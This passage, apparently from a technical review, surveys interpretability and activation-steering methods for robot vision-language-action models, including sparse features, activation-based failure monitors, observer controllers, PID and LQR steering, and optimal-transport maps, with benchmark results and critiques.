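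The robot model's training data matters more. Swann and colleagues followed pi0.5 during fine-tuning on DROID and saw coverage fall and run length rise, which means that its features became more specific to single episodes. Knowledge insulation, a training method that keeps the action expert's errors from altering the backbone, reversed the trend. The overall score changed very little, however. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 90,000, and 0.206 with knowledge insulation, and Swann and colleagues call the evidence weak.

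They also say that the features arise in robot training, because an autoencoder trained on the image encoder SigLIP, as it was before any robot training, shows no features tied to events such as grasps. But several layers of PaliGemma, which had already learned from images and text, lie between the image encoder and layer 5 of the robot model, so the features could have come from those layers. Training an autoencoder on layer 5 of the original PaliGemma would show which features existed before robot training.

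### A feature that moves the arm the wrong way

Ahmed and colleagues tested the named decisions by fixing a feature at 1.5 times the largest strength it had reached in training. In OpenVLA, 12 movements responded as named, and where the researchers could measure the distance, the arm moved 5 to 22 cm in the intended direction within twenty steps. Random directions, and other features fixed at the same multiple, raised the share of steps in that direction by at most eight percentage points.

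In pi0.5 the same method moved the arm along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. Steering with the feature named for forward movement along x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while random features gave 48%. The name was accurate, since the robot did move forward when the feature was active on its own. Ahmed and colleagues then computed how the model's output depends on the activation, and found that every direction that predicts forward movement, including linear probes trained with labels, pointed slightly against the direction that causes it.

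They attribute this to how pi0.5 encodes decisions. The flow-matching rule suggests a more specific reason. The expert has to predict the velocity A − ε from the mixture A^τ, and rearranging the definition of the mixture gives

A − ε = (A − A^τ)/(1 − τ)

The further the current mixture already points forward, the less velocity it needs to reach the same movement. A feature that mainly encodes the current mixture would therefore predict forward movement correctly but reduce it when amplified. Ahmed and colleagues found that, on the physical robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the expert's activations at the last step is a copy of the action. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and the explanation would still need to be tested at each of the ten steps.

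A feature that causes forward movement was given the opposite label, with low precision. Holding the feature at a fixed value raised the share of forward steps to 100%, but task success fell from 100% to zero. The name of a feature in pi0.5 therefore identifies the axis of movement, but only a trial can show which way along that axis the feature steers the robot.

### Detecting and explaining failures

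Monitoring a robot only involves reading its activations, so it avoids the problem of the sign. At each step, MIND's monitor records five numbers for every named feature: whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods of different lengths, and how often it has switched. A logistic model combines these numbers into a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score stays high for three frames. The score is a weighted sum, so the monitor can calculate each concept's exact contribution. A language model then describes the largest contributions in a short note.

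Sparse features are meant to explain failures that look the same from outside. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, the model may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. In one OpenVLA failure, the alarm came 32 steps after things had gone wrong. The main contributions to the alarm were the inactivity of features that are normally always on and the decision to close the gripper. The features for a grasped bowl never activated.

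The monitor detects failures about as well as one that reads the full activations. On pi0.5 in LIBERO, it reached an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.988, caught 99% of failures against 95%, and had false alarms in 3% of successful episodes against 6%. Failed episodes last longer, so Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the monitor was just measuring time. It raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 steps for a rule that raises one when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. The pi0.5 result uses a model based on decision trees, though, so the exact division into contributions doesn't apply to it.

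The explanations are much less reliable than the alarms. The note had the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record was right in 16, so the language model added nothing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which lacks the phases needed to tell one kind of failure from another.

On a physical Franka arm running pi0.5, the main monitors did not reliably beat chance, scoring 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect. One variant detected 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Ahmed and colleagues had fixed the set of variants in advance, but they chose this one because it performed best, which biases its result upward.

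### Features about the future

Since these alarms come mostly after a failure has begun, features with information about the next few seconds would be useful. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) looked for such features in ordinary vision-language-action models and in world action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Some world action models generate the future scene first and then choose a movement. Others predict both together, and some use scene prediction only during training.

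Mai and colleagues sort features into memorised features, reactive features that describe the present situation, and predictive features. They use the four statistics of Swann and colleagues and add three more. The first measures how closely a feature's direction matches the model's activations in the steps after the feature is active, keeping the best match. The second measures whether the feature stays active, and the third measures how well its strength predicts the coming movements.

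They report the clearest predictive features in the model that generates a predicted future before acting. Models that use prediction only in training compress this information, and models that predict scene and movement together mix it with other information about the trajectory. The groups overlap in behaviour. Cosmos Policy, the joint model, succeeded in 98.0% of LIBERO attempts and moved the wrong objects by 0.011 on average, compared with 96.6% and 0.211 for pi0.5. FastWAM, which uses prediction only in training, disturbed other objects about as much as pi0.5 (0.212).

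The first group consists of a single model, LingBot-VA, so the result could reflect that model rather than its design. Mai and colleagues also tested it on 50 tasks from a second simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, but within LIBERO they used only the Long suite. The measure of future match also overstates how much a feature reveals about the future. Robot activations change slowly, as Grant and colleagues saw in the similar codes of neighbouring steps, so a feature that describes only the present will resemble the next few activations too. Subtracting the feature's similarity to the present activation would give a better estimate.

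## Steering by a measured amount

Most of the steering experiments described so far, including those by Swann and colleagues and by Häon and colleagues, use a fixed steering strength, regardless of how strongly the activations already express the concept. A push for "up" therefore raises the arm further even when it is already high enough, and may be too weak when the arm is much too low.

The range of useful strengths can also be very narrow. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) measured it on Cosmos Policy, a world action model, in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*. Random noise in the camera images cut the model's success on five LIBERO-Long tasks to 26.6%. They then took a vector that represents clean images, multiplied it by a strength γ, and added it to the activations. Success rose to 50.8% at γ = 0.05 and 67.4% at 0.1,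 then fell to 32.6% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. The effect varied by task, and raising γ from 0.1 to 0.15 left one task at 80% but cut another from 77% to 13%.

One remedy is to measure the concept while the robot runs and correct only the difference from a target.

### The smallest correction that reaches the target

Buurmeijer and colleagues take the measurement from an observer, a linear probe that reads the feature ξ from x, the average of all token activations at one layer:

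ξ̂ = W · x + b

The user chooses a target interval from ξ_min to ξ_max. If the reading already lies inside it, the controller changes nothing. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector u that brings the reading into the interval:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to ξ_min ≤ W · (x + u) + b ≤ ξ_max

Suppose the reading is too low. Adding u changes it by W · u, which must be at least the gap, ξ_min − ξ̂. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, ‖W‖ ‖u‖, so u must be at least as long as the gap divided by ‖W‖. Only a vector that points along W is that short, which gives

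u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

When the reading is too high, ξ_max takes the place of ξ_min and the vector points the other way.

Take an activation with just two entries, x = (0.02, 0.01), and an observer with W = (3, 4) and b = 0. The reading is 3 · 0.02 + 4 · 0.01 = 0.10. For a target interval from 0.2 to 0.3, the gap is 0.10, and ‖W‖² is 25, so

u = 0.10 · (3, 4) / 25 = (0.012, 0.016)

The new activation, (0.032, 0.026), gives a reading of exactly 0.2. Changing only the second entry could also give 0.2, but it would take a shift of length 0.025, compared with 0.020 for u.

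A second activation, (0.05, 0.03), has a reading of 0.27. The controller leaves it unchanged, but a constant push of (0.012, 0.016) would raise the reading to 0.37, past the upper limit. A constant push shifts every reading by the same amount, so their spread does not change. Buurmeijer and colleagues show that, at layer 9 of pi0.5, such a push can bring the average reading into the target range while individual readings remain outside it.

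The same formula works for yes-or-no features. For these, the observer passes W · x + b through the sigmoid function, so a target such as "at least 90% probability" becomes a target of at least 2.2 for W · x + b.

The observer reads the average activation over tokens, but steering has to change the activations of individual tokens, and many different changes would shift the average by u. Buurmeijer and colleagues add u to every token and prove that this gives the smallest sum of squared changes. Any other choice equals u plus a deviation for each token. The deviations must average to zero, so they increase the sum of squares without changing the average. With N tokens, putting the whole change on one token would require a vector N times as long as u and make the sum of squares N times as large.

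This is the smallest change in Euclidean distance, which treats all entries of an activation alike. But the same shift can be normal for one entry and extreme for another. One could instead measure the shift relative to the usual variation by minimising uᵀΣ⁻¹u, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. The solution then points along ΣW, which in the earlier example of height and brightness is the concept direction (1, 0) rather than the probe's (1, −1). Buurmeijer and colleagues steer along W, so another direction might disturb the model less.

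### What the guarantee covers

After the correction, the observer's output always lies in the target interval. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only this output. The output can therefore reach the target without a matching change in the property the observer is meant to measure.

The correction can fail because the observer misjudges the feature. The controller moves a low reading only to the edge of the interval, so if the observer's errors go both ways equally often, the true value will still be too low in about half of the corrected cases. Setting the target slightly inside the true limit would help. Later layers may also make no use of the direction W, a risk noted with the probing results. Finally, the correction has no upper limit, so a target far from the current reading produces a large shift, and the formula includes no check that the result still resembles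 an activation the model would normally produce.

The controller partly corrects itself, because the robot's next camera image gives a new reading. If the arm is still too low, the reading is low again and the controller repeats the correction. In pi0.5 this happens once per action chunk, because the observer and controller work on the backbone. But the repeated correction is no larger than the previous one, so a model that responds weakly may stay short of the target for the whole episode.

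An observer still has the practical advantage that the user can state the target in centimetres. With a constant push, the user has to find a strength by trial and error, and a value such as 300 or 0.1 has no meaning outside one layer of one model.

### Layers and strengths

Before running the controller on a task, Buurmeijer and colleagues tested whether steering along W changes the command at all. They added αW at one layer of the backbone of pi0 and pi0-FAST, with several values of α, and compared the output with that of the unmodified model. They repeated this for each layer and averaged the results over 50 LIBERO episodes.

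A larger α generally produced a larger change in the intended part of the command for all six continuous parts (three for position, three for rotation). The gripper command also tended to follow α, but less regularly. pi0 and pi0-FAST behaved alike, so the result does not depend on whether a model outputs action tokens or uses an action expert. Buurmeijer and colleagues saw similar responses in the LIBERO and DROID versions of pi0.5.

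Pushes in later layers had less effect. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because activation vectors get longer from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size becomes relatively smaller. A second possible reason applies to pi0 but not to pi0-FAST. Each layer of pi0's action expert reads the matching layer of the backbone, so a push at an early layer affects what many of the expert's layers read, while a push near the end affects only one or two.

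The sweep shows that the command changes in the intended direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured only the part of the command they were steering, so it is unclear whether a push for "up" also moves the arm sideways. They also report no random-direction control. A small push along almost any vector has an effect that grows with the size of the push, so the smooth response alone would not be remarkable. However, an arbitrary vector would be unlikely to produce changes with the intended sign across six quantities and many layers.

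### Limits on how high the arm lifts

The closed-loop tests used pi0.5. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot carries a bowl to a plate, Buurmeijer and colleagues limited the arm's lift during transport to either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. Each method had 100 rollouts, ten per task, and a rollout counted as successful only if the robot completed the original task.

Their controller made the arm respect both limits much more often than the untouched model did, and kept task success high. Buurmeijer and colleagues plot its rates without stating them in the text. The alternatives did as follows:

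| Method | How it works | Lift at most 10 cm | Lift at least 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | describe the limit in the instruction | little change | little change |
| Value vectors | hold chosen neurons at a constant | about 74% | 0% |
| Rejection sampling | draw up to 100 chunks, keep the best | below 10% | below 10% |
| Action clipping | alter the commanded movement directly | works well | works well with a 4 cm margin |

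Rejection sampling draws several action chunks from the model, each from different random noise, and executes one that stays within the limit. If none does, it executes the one that comes closest. It failed even with 100 candidates. Evidently, pi0.5 lifts the bowl 10 to 20 cm in nearly every rollout, and different noise hardly changes this. When steering keeps the arm within the limit, it must therefore be producing movements that the model would almost never generate by chance.

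The two results for value vectors together are what one would expect if the intervention merely weakened the movement.

Buurmeijer and colleagues' correction requires one matrix multiplication per pass through the model and increases computing time by about 1%, measured over 50 passes on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Rejection sampling increased it by 16% with five candidates and 583% with a hundred, even though the candidates shared the backbone's computation.

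Action clipping, the strongest competing method and also the simplest, changes the network's output commands without changing the network itself, for example by adding upward movement when the arm is too low. It handled both limits well. The upper limit needed no tuning, but the lower one needed a margin of 4 cm because the arm can rise only so far in one step, so the correction has to begin early.

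Steering seems to add little when a limit can be written in the robot's coordinates. Clipping needs no labelled data or observer, and it changes the command directly, so its effect doesn't depend on how the network responds. Steering might let the model adapt the rest of the movement to the new height, but a clipped model can also adapt, because the next image shows where the arm is. Steering would have an advantage if it gave smoother paths or fewer failed tasks than clipping, but Buurmeijer and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe their method as a possible complement to output filters, which can come with guarantees about the action itself.

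### Which end of the bottle

Clipping is much less useful when the preference has no simple formula. In the LIBERO-Goal scene, the robot has to pick up a wine bottle, and a grasp at the base is more stable than one at the top. A rule for grasping the base would need the bottle's position and orientation, and would have to redirect the arm well before it reaches the bottle.

Buurmeijer and colleagues trained an observer to predict which grasp a rollout will end in, and steered towards the base. They ran each method from 100 starting positions:

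| Method | Grasp at the base | Grasp at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched pi0.5 | 28% | 72% |
| Better of two prompts | 40% | 60% |
| Value vectors | 3% | 97% |
| Observer and controller | 73% | 27% |

The rise from 28% to 73% is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gain from prompting is less than two standard errors. The prompts stressed either where to grasp or which direction to approach from, and better wording might achieve more.

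Value vectors moved the choice by 25 points in the wrong direction, so an intervention with the wrong content can evidently shift this choice a lot. That makes a random-direction control more important here than in most tests, but Buurmeijer and colleagues do not include one.

Timing also limits what steering can do here. According to the paper, the eventual grasp may not be readable from the activations early in the episode, and a later correction can't undo a completed grasp. An observer for the choice is useful only after the activations begin to differ and before the gripper closes. Some of the remaining 27% may be cases where the activations differed too late. The paper also repeats the comparison on a physical arm with a mug and several other objects.

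### Changing the strength during the rollout

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, June 2026) introduces CTRL-STEER, which measures the robot's actual height or speed and uses that feedback to adjust the steering strength at every step. Because the measurement comes from the robot and not from its activations, a probe error can't mislead the controller.

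The quantity they adjust is the coefficient of ten value vectors in OpenVLA. They selected these by their word lists, much as Häon and colleagues did, but for six words at once ("up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward"), and removed neurons with mixed meanings by hand. The error at step t is the difference between the target and the measured value, e_t = c* − c_t. A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, turns the errors into a coefficient:

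α_t = 4.0 e_t + 0.5 (e_0 + … + e_t) + 1.0 (e_t − e_(t−1))

The first term reacts to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so the correction grows if the arm keeps failing to respond. The controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues can't do this. The third depends on how fast the error changes and damps the correction as the arm approaches the target. Babu and colleagues keep α between 0 and 20. For height, the target is twice the arm's starting height, and for speed it is 30 cm per second.

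They also used reinforcement learning to train a second controller, a small network that chooses a separate coefficient for each of the ten neurons. The reward combines height or speed with task success. The network starts from the PID controller's behaviour and must be trained separately for each task.

The comparison covers 800 LIBERO rollouts per method. The averages over the four suites are as follows:

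| Steering | Mean height | Success (height) | Mean speed | Success (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Constant 5 | 0.791 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Constant 10 | 0.790 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Constant 20 | 0.756 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID | 0.791 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.787 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

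Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback gives a better trade-off between the concept and the task. The success rates support the part about the task, because the two controllers avoid the collapse that a constant of 20 causes. But none of the methods raises the arm or speeds it up on average. The reinforcement-learning controller leaves the arm half a centimetre lower than no steering at all, and the PID controller's results are nearly the same as those without steering.

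They argue that mean height is a poor measure because the arm has to come down to grasp things whatever the steering does, so they add up the height above a threshold over the whole episode. However, failed attempts run until the time limit, which increases this sum. On X-VLA, a constant of 20 raised the sum from 162 to 627, but both the mean height and the 95th percentile fell, and success dropped from 59% to 25%. The arm was not going higher, so the sum presumably rose because the attempts lasted longer.

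The choice of neurons may explain the poor result for height. Babu and colleagues describe one set of ten neurons for motion in general, and the PID controller gives all ten the same coefficient. If the set includes both "up" and "down" neurons, strengthening them together would not favour upward movement. The reinforcement-learning controller could in principle learn to favour the "up" neurons, but its reward also depends on success, and if success is weighted heavily enough, the controller can get a high reward while barely steering.

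The PID settings for speed suggest that the push was weak. The average speed is about 14 cm per second, roughly 16 below the target. With the error in centimetres per second, the first term would be 4.0 × 16 = 64, far above the cap of 20, and the controller would have stayed at the cap for nearly the whole episode. But success was 1.9% with a constant push of 20 and 72.5% with the PID controller, so the error was probably in metres per second, which makes the first term 0.64. If the sum of errors covers the 20 steps that Babu and colleagues give as the control horizon, the second term adds about 1.6. The total push is then a little over 2, less than half of the weakest constant they tried, which also left speed and success unchanged.

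Success rose to 76.1%, about two standard errors above the untouched model, so the gain may be real. But it may have nothing to do with speed, because the controller was trained on each task with a reward for completing it, which is a small form of fine-tuning. When Babu and colleagues trained the controller without starting from the PID controller's behaviour, success averaged 71.0%, the same as with no steering.

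CTRL-STEER looks better on a second set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm per second and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A constant steering strength of 20 made the arm faster still, at 25.2 cm per second, but success fell to 14.9%. On these tasks, the method improved the trade-off between speed and success, as it was meant to. But the arm in this benchmark may have more room to speed up without dropping things, so the result needs repeating on other tasks before it can outweigh those from the four LIBERO suites.

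Babu and colleagues' reason for using feedback is also only partly right. They say the model can't compute speed in a single pass because speed depends on several time steps. Measured speed does depend on history, because the arm takes time to follow its commands. But OpenVLA's command is a change in the gripper's pose, so the size of that change is the commanded speed, and a single pass determines it.

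Steering modestly increased the time per step, from 0.187 seconds to 0.202 with the PID controller (8%) and 0.209 with the learned one (12%). These times exclude the training rollouts for each task.

### Planning the correction across layers

Neither controller accounts for how the network's later layers will transform the correction. Hong and colleagues do so with WA-LQR, published in July 2026. It uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method from control theory that *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) had already adapted to steering language models. Hong and colleagues applied it to world action models, aiming to keep a robot working when its conditions change.

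They record activations under good and bad conditions, such as clean and noisy images, and use the average difference as the concept direction. Because activations are very large, they keep only the 64 dimensions in which these differences are greatest. In that smaller space, a change at one layer leads to an almost proportional change at the next:

e_(l+1) ≈ A_l e_l + B_l u_l

Here e_l is the deviation from the target at layer l, u_l is the correction there, and A_l and B_l are matrices computed from the network. WA-LQR chooses all the corrections together to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. It works backwards from the last layer to compute one fixed matrix per layer. At run time, it only multiplies the measured deviation at each layer by that layer's matrix.

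With a single layer and a single number, the cost is q(e + u)² + r u², and the best correction is

u = −q e / (q + r)

If q and r are equal, WA-LQR removes half of the error. In the toy case with a gap of 0.10, it would add 0.05 to the reading, while the controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues adds the full 0.10. A larger r weakens the steering. Hong and colleagues increase r during the episode, so the steering is strongest in the first action chunks and then fades.

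On Cosmos Policy, they tested five LIBERO-Long tasks for each kind of disturbance, with 30 trials per task:

| Disturbance | No steering | Constant push | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Gripper starts elsewhere | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Noisy images | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

Their other baseline, splitting the instruction into subtasks, did no better than no steering, and its success rate on noisy images fell to 0.7%. The gains from WA-LQR are a little over two standard errors for the first two disturbances and much more for the third. It differs from the constant push by less than two standard errors in every row, and the constant push does better on noisy images. Hong and colleagues suggest that noise separates the activations so clearly that a simple push is enough. The 67.3% is the best result from the strength sweep on the same five tasks, so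 a user who had to guess the strength would probably get less. Hong and colleagues also searched for good WA-LQR settings, but they report no matching sweep to show whether it is less sensitive to its settings.

Steering barely helped on another world action model, LingBot-VA. The constant push reduced success on noisy images from 59% to 38%, while WA-LQR left it at 56%. In this model, a linear boundary could hardly separate the activations from good and bad conditions. Across tasks and models, steering helped more when the separation was better, so one can check how well the recorded activations separate before trying to steer.

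Hong and colleagues chose the test tasks by grouping tasks whose activations responded similarly to a disturbance. They computed the direction on one task and used it to steer the others in its group. They know of no way to predict which tasks will share a direction, so each new setting requires repeating the analysis. The user also has to know in advance which disturbance the robot will meet, because each disturbance has its own direction.

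## When one fixed direction is not enough

The observer-based controller adjusts its steering strength from moment to moment, but always steers along the same vector. Like most steering methods, it relies on one vector meaning "higher" or "faster" whatever the robot is doing.

A toy example shows how steering with one fixed vector can fail. Suppose an activation is a single number, the arm's sideways velocity, which is positive when the arm moves right. Slow movements have the values −1 and +1, and fast ones have −5 and +5. Both groups average zero, so the mean-difference vector from slow to fast is zero and adding it does nothing. Adding any other fixed value speeds up the arm in one direction and slows it down in the other.

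Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and some combination of them may vary with speed regardless of which way the arm moves, so a fixed vector could still work. Four papers from 2026 propose more elaborate methods. Because the mean-difference vector requires only two averages, a fair test of each method is whether it outperforms that vector when both are applied at the same place in the network and tuned equally.

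### A direction for each state

Jeong and colleagues, whose paper dates from September 2026, start with reading. For control, a mug's present height matters less than its height after the next action chunk. Let x be the current state of the scene, u the planned chunk, F_u(x) the state after the robot has executed it, and ψ the quantity of interest, such as the mug's height. They look for a probe of the form

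ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x) · γ(u)

λ(x) is the model's activation, and γ(u) is a set of probe weights that depends on the chunk u. An ordinary probe has fixed weights, so its output for a given activation is the same whether the robot is about to lift the mug or leave it alone.

Their smallest example is a vehicle on a flat floor with a sideways position p and a heading θ, where zero means straight ahead. After one chunk, its sideways position is

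p + θ · D + T

where D is the distance it drives and T is the sideways shift from turning on the way. If θ is 0.2, driving one metre increases p by 20 cm. If θ is −0.2, the same drive decreases p by 20 cm. Someone who wants to increase p must therefore favour longer drives in the first state and shorter ones in the second. The steering direction for p comes out as (p, θ, 1), which contains the state itself.

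To generalise this, they describe a chunk by its signature, a list that starts with the total of each command over time and continues with totals of products of earlier and later commands. They prove that if the dynamics are smooth and the chunk is short enough, some activation vector of finite length lets probes of this kind predict several quantities at once, to any desired accuracy. The proof constructs such a vector, but a trained model need not contain one. The smoothness condition is also restrictive, because the motion of a mug changes abruptly when the gripper touches it.

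Steering requires a stronger assumption, about how the model chooses a chunk:

π(u) ∝ μ(u) · exp(λ · S(u))

S(u) is the signature and μ(u) is a preference that doesn't depend on the activation. The activation thus affects the log-probability of a chunk linearly, much as a language model's last activation affects the scores of words. If this holds and the probe is exact, pushing the activation along the direction for the current state raises the expected value of ψ at a rate equal to the variance of ψ among the chunks the model might choose. The expected value therefore never falls, but steering achieves little where all those chunks lead to the same outcome.

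A flow-matching expert doesn't choose chunks by this formula, and Jeong and colleagues present it as an abstraction rather than a description of any architecture. Their first test uses the vehicle with 671 possible chunks and a policy they built to satisfy the assumption. As the steering strength went from 0 to 4 to 8, the expected sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 to 0.255. This confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about trained models.

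The second test uses OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO-Long task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. The data include 788 states from 50 layouts, and 32 candidate action chunks were executed from each of 404 states. On held-out episodes, an ordinary probe predicted the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.96 and its height after the chunk with an R² of 0.64. A probe that also received the chunk predicted the height after the chunk with an R² of 0.95.

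Most of that gain comes from knowing the chunk. With each chunk's effect held fixed across states, the probe predicted the mugs' movement with an R² of 0.80 to 0.95. Letting the effect vary with the state raised this to between 0.90 and 0.98. On this task, a chunk evidently has much the same effect in most states.

To steer, they backpropagate through the model's own output network to get the gradient of the predicted outcome with respect to the last layer's activation, and they recompute this gradient in every state. The table shows the median change in each quantity, in millimetres, between a push of −8 and a push of +8 over 20 held-out states. All pushes were of equal size.

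| Quantity | Recomputed direction | Action-dependent probe weights | Ordinary probe weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug height | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| White mug nearer its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Gripper nearer the white mug | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The quantity rose steadily as the push grew in 138 of 140 states, and the direction nearly matched the one a simulator would give. The useful finding is that a probe can supply the gradient without a simulator. A helpful direction is expected in nearly every state, because a small step along the gradient of any smooth network raises its output.

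The comparison omits the most relevant fixed alternatives, a mean-difference vector and the average of the recomputed directions over all states. It uses ordinary probe weights instead, which are a weak baseline because they can point the wrong way for steering even when another fixed direction would work. The push also acts just before the network that outputs the commands, so one could use the same probe to correct the commands directly.

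In closed loop, the direction was recomputed before every new chunk. After 2.4 seconds in one held-out episode, the gripper was 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm with steering towards it and 20 cm with steering away from it. Steering towards the yellow mug brought the gripper about 3 cm closer to it, but the arm still headed for the white one. At these strengths, the method shifts the path by a few centimetres but doesn't change the goal.

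### Moving one cloud of activations onto another

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (*DiMaS*, July 2026) study models with a flow-matching action expert. They labelled each activation in SmolVLA with the speed of the command it belonged to, and trained a linear classifier to separate the slowest quarter from the fastest. The classifier was right at most 87% of the time in the backbone and almost always in the expert's later denoising steps. But adding a multiple of the classifier's direction to the fast activations did not move them to where the slow ones lie. A constant shift moves a cloud of points without changing its shape, and the fast and slow clouds have different shapes.

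This diagnosis is weaker than it looks. The speed label comes from the command, and late in the denoising the activations contain an almost finished command, so high accuracy there is expected. The mismatch appears in a two-dimensional projection for one layer and one denoising step. Steering also only has to slow the arm, and a shift that matches the clouds poorly might still do that.

DiMaS replaces the constant shift with a map from one cloud to the other. The team records activations in the expert's second-to-last layer and keeps a source group, say the slowest quarter, and a target group, the fastest quarter. An optimal-transport algorithm then pairs source points with target points so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. In the toy case, it pairs −1 with −5 and +1 with +5, at a cost of 16 + 16 = 32, because the crossed pairing would cost 36 + 36 = 72. Each slow movement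 is thus matched with a fast one in the same direction, which no fixed vector could do. (The real algorithm can split a point among several partners.)

At run time, a linear classifier checks whether an activation h already has the desired property. If it doesn't, the method finds the nearest recorded source point P(h), looks up its partner T(P(h)), and moves h part of the way there:

h ← (1 − α)h + α T(P(h))

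With the default α = 0.5, the toy activation −1 becomes −3. The method applies a separate map at each of the ten denoising steps. Computing the maps for one LIBERO suite takes about 85 minutes, and using them adds at most 6.2 ms per chunk.

In LIBERO, DiMaS made both pi0.5 and SmolVLA move faster or slower as intended, mostly without much loss of task success. It also changed how far pi0.5 moved its gripper up and down, but this reduced success more. On LIBERO-Object, reducing vertical movement kept the arm too low to lift things into the basket. On the Long suite, slowing the arm reduced success from 96% to 90%. For pi0.5, success dropped clearly only when α exceeded 0.5, while for SmolVLA it dropped at lower values.

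In pi0.5, steering in layers 15 to 17 of the expert slowed the arm, but the same procedure in layers 3 to 9 sped it up. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar reversal with sparse features, so even a map that follows the shape of the activations can steer the wrong way.

Khayatan and colleagues then tested how far the control carries over to tasks that the map had never seen. They learned maps in four ways:

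- from one task, tested on new starting positions of that task;
- from all ten tasks of a suite, tested on new starting positions;
- from some tasks of a suite, tested on its other tasks;
- from one suite, tested on a different suite.

Slowing the arm transferred well. The effect remained significant for pi0.5 on unseen tasks from the same suite, and maps learned from ten tasks gave a steadier effect than maps learned from one. Results were weakest on LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks include pushing objects and operating a stove. When pi0.5 used a map from another suite on LIBERO-Goal, the shift was still in the right direction but missed the 0.01 significance threshold (p = 0.032).

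Speeding up was less robust. With a map from a different suite, pi0.5 showed no significant change on Spatial (p = 0.49) or Goal (p = 0.57). Increasing vertical movement worked in only a few cases. The lookup is a likely reason for the decline, because in an unfamiliar task the nearest recorded activation may belong to a different movement, and the method then mixes part of that movement into the command.

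Khayatan and colleagues attribute the difference between slowing and speeding up to the model's usual behavior, since a successful attempt naturally slows down and lowers the gripper to grasp or place something. Mixing activations could also be responsible. Averaging two movements in different directions gives a movement shorter than their average length, so blending in almost any other activation should slow the arm somewhat. Blending in randomly chosen activations would show how much of the slowing depends on the map, but the researchers report no such control. The successful speed-ups are better evidence for DiMaS than the slowdowns because blending tends to slow the arm.

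The comparison between DiMaS and the mean-difference vector is unequal. The vector acts in every layer of the backbone, while DiMaS acts in one layer of the action expert, where speed is much easier to read. Only a regression baseline, modelled on the observer-based correction, was tested in both the backbone and the expert. Its results were also inconsistent, but a correction of that kind can be very small. Testing a mean-difference vector in the same expert layer, at all ten denoising steps and with a tuned strength, would show whether the transport map is worth the 85 minutes it takes.

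### Features with several dimensions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder also assigns one direction to each feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) gives each feature several directions instead.

Some quantities have more than one coordinate, such as the gripper's position in space, and others may follow a curve through the activation space. Such a curve is like a spiral staircase, in that one number is enough to describe how far up someone has climbed, but the staircase itself takes up three dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder covers the spiral with many features, each active on a short stretch, and the researcher has to discover afterwards that they belong together.

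A block-sparse featurizer assigns each feature g a block of b directions, the rows of a matrix D_g, and describes the activation with b numbers per feature, z_g:

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

For each activation, the autoencoder keeps the blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖ and sets all others to zero. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block gives the feature's value. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as for an ordinary autoencoder. With a block size of b = 1, the method is an ordinary autoencoder that also allows negative strengths, so the team trained both on the same data, changing only the block size, and compared 21 active blocks of three numbers with 63 active single features.

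They also used far more data than earlier studies, about 50 million activations per layer, and kept the activations for each image patch and word separate. In one layer of MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model, a single block represents both how far the gripper is open and which side of it a patch shows. The ordinary autoencoder needed one feature for each side. A block in pi0.5 tracks the gripper's position in space during an episode, although the model receives joint angles, not positions.

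In the steering tests on MolmoAct2, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The team looked for a small set of features they could edit to redirect the predicted movement to the other object. As a reference, they replaced entire activations with those recorded when the other object was the target. A recovery of 100% means the feature edit moved the end of the predicted path as far as the full replacement did, and in the same direction.

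| Where the edit acts | Blocks edited | Recovery | Single features edited | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
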